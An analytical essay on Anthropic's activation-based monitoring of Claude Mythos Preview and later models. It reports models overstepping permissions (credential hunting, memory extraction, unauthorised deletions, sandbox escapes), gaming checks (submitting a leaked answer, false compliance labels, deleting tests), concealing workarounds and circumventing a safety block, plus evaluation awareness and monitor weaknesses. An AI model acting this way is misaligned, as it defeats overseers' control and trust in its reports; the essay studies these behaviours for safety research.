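This warning is about how a model tends to behave after training, and a developer can respond by changing the data or training the model again. Anthropic suggests using emotion vectors to monitor a model while it is working. A jump in the "desperate" reading could prompt someone to check what the model was about to do. The blackmail and coding experiments did not test how many false alarms this would cause. Anthropic has since examined emotion vectors in connection with destructive actions by a later model, Claude Mythos Preview.

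A monitor that relied on the "desperate" reading could raise many false alarms. The reading rose when Claude noticed during a long coding session that it had used much of its token budget. It was also very high when a user said they planned to kill themselves that night and Claude urged them to call a crisis line. If the monitor ended every conversation in which the reading was high, it would cut that user off.

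## Features of wrongdoing inside Claude Mythos Preview

A developer that sees a high reading can have somebody read the transcript instead of ending the conversation. Anthropic did this while training Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at breaking into software that in April 2026 the company offered it only to selected partners, for defensive work. The model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's published account of its testing, includes a study of the model's activations during misconduct. Most of the analyses concern earlier versions of the model, and Anthropic believes the final version misbehaves less often and less severely.

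In most cases of misconduct, the model went too far to finish a job, for example by searching for credentials it hadn't been given or deleting files without permission. Anthropic found no significant evidence that the model was pursuing a hidden goal of its own.

### Choosing which transcripts to read

The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two thirds of the way through the network. They listed concepts in advance, including deception, reward hacking and distress, and used contrasting pairs of examples to find the features that matched each one. At intervals during the later stages of training, they sampled transcripts of the model's work and recorded each feature's highest activation in each transcript. They flagged a transcript if this value reached the 99th percentile of a reference set.

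A Claude model then sorted the flagged transcripts into groups. The researchers discarded groups in which a feature was active only because Mythos Preview was reading about the concept or writing fiction about it. They filtered the rest for worrying behaviour and read the worst cases themselves.

This second stage removes false alarms like the novel about a swindler. Separating real misconduct from false alarms depends mostly on this stage, because the cutoff flags about 1% of ordinary transcripts for each feature, whatever they contain. With 20 features whose false alarms were independent, about 18% of ordinary transcripts would get at least one flag (1 − 0.99²⁰). Anthropic doesn't report how many flags it discarded, so nobody outside the company can calculate what share of the flags pointed to real misconduct.

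One flagged transcript contained no obvious misconduct. The model had to delete files as part of a change, but a bug in the training setup left it without a tool for doing so, so it emptied them instead. A feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active as it considered emptying them. The solution was valid, but Anthropic worried that if the model was rewarded for ignoring an implied restriction when its activations represented doing so as wrong, it might learn to ignore other restrictions too, as in emergent misalignment.

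Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that the monitoring revealed, but it never used the readings as a training signal. If it had, the model might have learned to produce lower readings while behaving just as badly.

### Turning one feature up and down

In one session, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the result with a digital signature. The model didn't have the credentials to sign it and reported this. The user replied, "But you did it before!" The model then looked for credentials in places it had not been invited to search, and finally tried to extract them from the memory of a running program.

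A feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active at times during the session and peaked when the model proposed searching the memory. Features for persisting after failure and trying a fallback method were also active. Anthropic speculates that the model's desire to do what the user wanted outweighed its assessment of the risk.

The researchers then had the model continue this transcript many times while they steered the "unsafe and risky code" feature. Amplifying the feature strongly suppressed the search for credentials, often because the model stopped, called the task unsafe and refused to go on. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the feature simply drove the model towards unsafe acts. Damping the feature also made the search less common, but without refusals. The model didn't consider searching the memory and went on with the task by ordinary means.

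In some other settings, for which Anthropic gives no figures, moderate amplification made the misconduct more common, and refusals became dominant only at higher strengths. Anthropic therefore proposes that such features have a "dual role". A little amplification makes the unsafe idea more prominent, so the model is more likely to act on it, but with stronger amplification the idea's negative associations trigger guilt or refusal, which can stop the model from acting.

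Some invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose the feature affects both whether the model considers an unsafe act and whether it goes ahead after considering it:

| Strength of the feature | Considers the act | Goes ahead if it considers it | Performs the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Medium | 80% | 70% | 56% |
| High | 100% | 5% | 5% |

The model rarely performs the act when the feature is strongly damped or strongly amplified, but for different reasons. With the feature damped, the model resembles Clara, who doesn't want another glass of wine. With it amplified, the model is more like a guest who notices the wine but asks for water because she has to drive home. A monitor that treated every higher reading as more dangerous would overestimate the danger at the top of this range.

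### Other explanations of the result

The damping result is better evidence than the amplification result that the feature helps the model come up with the unsafe option, as well as representing danger. On the simpler theory that the feature only represents danger, amplifying it would still cause refusals, just as adding a harmfulness direction does in Llama 3. But damping it should weaken the model's representation of the danger and so make the model more likely to search the memory. Instead, damping made the model less likely to search it.

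Part of the pattern may be due to the choice of transcript, which the researchers picked because the model had searched for credentials in it. If the model did so nearly every time without steering, almost any disturbance could only make it search less often. This might be why amplification increased misconduct elsewhere but not here. It wouldn't explain why amplification led to refusals and damping did not.

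Another possibility is that the model refuses whenever its activations are sufficiently strange. Anthropic partly answers this objection by reporting that misconduct fell well before the steering was strong enough to make the output incoherent. Steering with equal strength in random directions would be a better test. Anthropic used such controls in its experiments on evaluation awareness, but reports none for this feature.

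The researchers added the vector at every token, including those of the user's request, so the amplified feature may have made the whole request look unsafe to the model. In that case, the model was refusing the request rather than restraining an impulse of its own. Steering only while the model writes its plan would separate these explanations. In the original session, the feature peaked when the model proposed its riskiest step, and the model took that step anyway. If the feature can restrain the model, it was too weak to do so that time without amplification.

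Anthropic also cites the feature's similarity to emotion vectors. The ten most similar vectors all represent unpleasant, agitated emotions, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged". These three have a similarity of 0.13 to the feature, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. This is probably not chance, because two random directions in a model with 4,096 numbers per layer, like Llama-3.1-8B, would typically have a similarity of about 1/√4,096, or 0.016. But 0.13² is less than 0.02, so each of these three vectors accounts for under 2% of the feature's direction. The emotion vectors also resemble one another, so the ten matches are not independent evidence.

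The feature may also combine two things that a larger sparse autoencoder would separate, such as the idea of risky code and a warning about it. If so, steering the first should make unsafe acts more common, and steering the second should produce refusals. The dual role would then result from this autoencoder rather than from how the model works, and the solution would be to find a better feature.

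### Calm before a destructive act

The researchers next studied actions that are hard to undo and that the user had not authorised, such as deleting files, or changing a live database when asked only what was wrong with it. They took real sessions from the company's internal use of Claude Code, its programming tool, cut each off just before a destructive action, and had the model continue from there.

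The model was generally less likely to act destructively if it first wrote out its reasoning. Adding emotion vectors for "peaceful" or "relaxed" made it reason less often and act destructively more often. Vectors for frustration and paranoia had the opposite effects, as did persona vectors for being perfectionist, cautious or analytical.

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, adding "calm" had reduced both blackmail and cheating. Anthropic suggests that positive emotions push the model to act now, while negative ones and rigour make it stop and think. This could explain why the results differ, since blackmail takes planning but a hasty deletion happens when the model doesn't stop to think. Negative emotions can still accompany misconduct in Mythos Preview, whose desperation readings climbed as it repeatedly failed at a task, then fell once it had cheated on the test. A company can't use "calm" as a general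 sign of safety, even within a single model.

The readings without steering matched the steering results. Before destructive actions, average readings for positive emotions were higher, and those for negative emotions and rigour lower, than in otherwise similar transcripts. But in the comparison transcripts the model went on to reason, so the readings may reflect whether the model is about to act or think more than whether the act is destructive. Comparing destructive actions with harmless ones would be a better test.

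Anthropic found that the causal effects of individual features often changed during later training, so a steering experiment on one version of a model is uncertain evidence about the next. In some cases the researchers learned more by searching the training data for phrases or commands from the bad behaviour, and they found examples that had directly reinforced it.

### Before and after a leaked answer

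Knowing when a feature becomes active can help distinguish an accident from a plan. In one session, the model had instructions not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, it wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results.

No worrying feature was active while the model wrote the search. Once the answer appeared, features for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active. The model submitted the leaked number without disclosing the leak. It also widened the margin of error so that the result would look "tight but not implausibly tight". Features for avoiding suspicion and for strategic manipulation were active as it did this.

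The ban on reading the records was in the instructions from the start, so the cheating features should have been active earlier if they responded only to the topic of forbidden answers. Their timing suggests that they responded to the model having the answer. The timing is also weaker evidence for Anthropic's conclusion that the search was an accident, because a sparse autoencoder can miss a concept. The features add little evidence of a cover-up, since the model had written down its reason for widening the margin.

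The feature readings came early enough that a monitor reacting to them could have intervened between the leak and the submission. Checking transcripts only when the answer came in would have caught the cheating too late.

The internal evidence was more informative in another session, where the model found a way to edit files it had no permission to edit. It designed the workaround to remove itself afterwards, and gave a plausible reason in a comment, that this would keep later comparisons of the files tidy. But features for concealment were active, and the activation verbalizer's output included "cleanup to avoid detection". Someone reading only the comment would have found it harder to tell whether the model was being tidy or hiding what it had done.

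### Getting round a rule without thinking it wrong

The model can also bypass a check while its activations suggest that it considers this legitimate. In one session, a safety system blocked it from writing a script that would turn off permission checks. It agreed that the block was appropriate, and a "policy violation" feature was active. It then left the forbidden setting out of the script but made it easy for the user to restore, with a comment explaining how.

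Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violation were active while the model wrote the comment, although the comment mentioned none of these. But in the verbalizer's descriptions from when the safety system first blocked the model, the task was legitimate and leaving the setting to the user was "the right call". Anthropic concludes that the features show the model was circumventing a check, but don't show that it thought this was wrong. The safety system blocked the second attempt too, and the model then wrote a script without the setting.

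In Aristotle's terms, we can't tell from the features whether the model was like Daniel, who drinks against his own judgement, or like Victor, who sees nothing wrong with drinking. The verbalizer's output suggests that the model was like Victor, but it could also be an excuse, since people who give in to temptation often describe what they are doing as reasonable.

In its summary of the findings, Anthropic makes the stronger claim that the model often recognises that an action is transgressive while taking it. The evidence supports this well for the cover-ups. For the search for credentials, however, Anthropic accepts that neither the features nor the verbalizer gave clear evidence that the model knew its actions were wrong.

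The researchers chose these transcripts because the model had misbehaved, so the case studies also don't show how often a "concealment" feature is active when the model conceals nothing. The early recordings of the readiness potential had the same limitation.

### Signs that the model suspects a test

A model that can recognize a test may behave better in tests than elsewhere. This recognition is called *evaluation awareness*. It is verbalized when the model mentions the test in its reasoning or reply, and latent when the only signs of it are in the activations.

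The researchers looked for evaluation awareness in automated audits, in which another AI model plays a user and tries to draw out bad behaviour. They left out transcripts in which the scenario mentioned testing or monitoring. They applied the verbalizer to the colon that introduces each of the model's turns and graded the resulting descriptions for signs of this awareness. About 83.0% of turns contained no signs, 9.4% were ambiguous, and 7.6% contained evaluation awareness, which in most cases the model had not put into words.

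Latent awareness appeared at some point in about 29% of conversations and in more than half of investigations, each of which could contain several conversations. Some investigations ended with an open debriefing about the test, which may have raised the second figure.

The verbalizer found latent awareness of being tested in only seven of about 2,700 turns (0.3%) from 465 ordinary Claude Code transcripts. If it falsely reported this awareness at a constant rate, it should have found it as often there as in the audits. But the audits contained far more shutdown threats, crimes and emergencies than ordinary programming sessions do, so the verbalizer may partly be detecting dramatic situations. Anthropic acknowledges that false signs could be more common in high-stakes real use.

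In one audit, a simulated credit union customer hinted at suicide. The model's written reasoning treated the customer as someone who might be in distress, and the model gently offered crisis line details. The verbalizer's description included "This is an AI safety test scenario". If that description is accurate, the model offered help even though it registered the conversation as a test. If a real person at risk of suicide wrote to the model, an operator who trusted the verbalizer might wrongly dismiss the conversation as a test.

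### What happens when researchers suppress the suspicion

Anthropic saw no obvious difference in alignment scores between the scenarios that produced the most latent awareness and the others. This is only weak evidence that awareness doesn't affect the scores, because the scenarios also differed in how tempting they were.

Steering is a better test. In an early version of the model, the researchers subtracted vectors for recognising a test, being sensitive to monitoring, and behaving differently when observed. As a control, they subtracted vectors built from sentence pairs unrelated to these concepts, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

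Suppressing the three awareness vectors led to moderately more misconduct. Helping users with harmful requests increased the most. Deception increased less, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. Power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Even with steering, Mythos Preview misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 did without it. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi reports that Anthropic had also found modest increases in misconduct when it suppressed evaluation awareness in that model.

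The increase suggests that some of the model's good behaviour depends on these representations, but not necessarily on a belief that it is being tested. A model that suspects a test may also suspect that the user has bad intentions. If subtracting the vector reduced both suspicions, the model would help with more harmful requests, which was the behaviour that increased most.

Anthropic also describes two training sessions in which the model seemed to be thinking about a grader without mentioning one. In the first, it broke a rule about how to do the task and added a label to its work falsely stating that it had followed the rule. The verbalizer described this as a signal to "potential checkers". In the second, it deleted a test file that its changes had broken, despite instructions not to modify test files. For about a tenth of the tokens, the verbalizer produced descriptions of a grader,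 some of which included worry about a penalty for deleting tests.

The false label is suspicious even without reading activations, because it had no other use in the program. The evidence for the deletion is harder to assess because the prompt mentioned a reward for passing tests, so the model had information about grading throughout. Anthropic did not test whether thoughts of a grader caused the model's actions in either session. It could do so for the false label by suppressing those thoughts and checking whether the label still appeared.

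### Doubts about the labels and descriptions

The sparse autoencoder showed no feature for graders in the session with the deleted test, although graders came up repeatedly in the verbalizer's output. Anthropic trusts the verbalizer here and suspects that the autoencoder was too small to have learned such a feature. If so, the absence of a feature is only weak evidence that the model isn't representing a concept. The verbalizer's results on evaluation awareness were also only weakly related to those of a second method, a noisy probe built from prompts that did or did not mention a test.

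The verbalizer is an earlier version of Mythos Preview that the researchers trained to describe activations. Anthropic warns that it can invent details, but treats a concept as solidly established if it keeps appearing in descriptions of different tokens. Repetition protects against random mistakes but not against a consistent bias, such as a tendency to describe any dramatic conversation as a safety test. The researchers could check for this bias by removing the test-awareness direction from the activations and seeing whether the verbalizer still mentioned a test.

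Feature labels can mislead too, like those of the "deception" features that DeLeeuw and colleagues found inactive during most of a model's lies.

Some outside critics doubt that any of this reveals what the model is trying to do. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger thezvi quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, who argues that researchers can't yet decode a model's preferences "at even the thermostat level". Decoding them at that level would mean identifying what state of affairs the model acts to bring about, as we can identify the temperature a thermostat is set to maintain. The experiment on risky code falls well short of that, because it shows that a feature can change what the model does in a given session, but not what the model would pursue in a new one.

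Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objects that Anthropic treated strange behaviour as something to train away rather than as a warning. Keeping the readings out of the training signal is a partial defence, because the features can then remain useful as evidence. But Anthropic did change training in response to some of what it found. If it does this often enough, it may select models whose misconduct the features don't detect.

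### Later Claude models

Anthropic reported similar evidence for Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, saying that the model still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions and that its activations indicated it was aware they were transgressive. In April, Anthropic had rated the overall risk from misaligned models "very low". By September, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low".

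*Claude Opus 4.8*, a review of the system card for that later model, reports that Anthropic found more verbalized evaluation awareness in it than in Mythos Preview, although another set of tests gave the opposite result. thezvi had predicted that future Opus models would get better at recognising tests but mention them less.

Anthropic has also changed how it measures evaluation awareness. In the newer method, an investigator with tools for reading activations reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect the awareness to a specific choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives rates by this measure of 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2, announced in November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*,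 2026).

We can't compare these figures directly with the 29% for Mythos Preview, which counted conversations with any latent awareness, whether or not it affected a choice. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changes the behaviour of Mythos 5.2, or in which direction. This omission is serious, since a model that suspects a test might behave better to pass it, or worse because it thinks nobody will be harmed. The judge's score doesn't establish the effect either, because it comes from reviewing transcripts and not from steering.

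The omission makes an apparently large improvement hard to interpret. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computer system meant to keep a model contained. Most of the tasks could be solved only by getting out. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. But Mythos 5.2 also said more often than earlier models that it suspected it was being tested, and Help Net Security reports that Anthropic thinks this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Running the same scenarios with the test-awareness vector suppressed would help show how much of the improvement depends on the model recognising a test.
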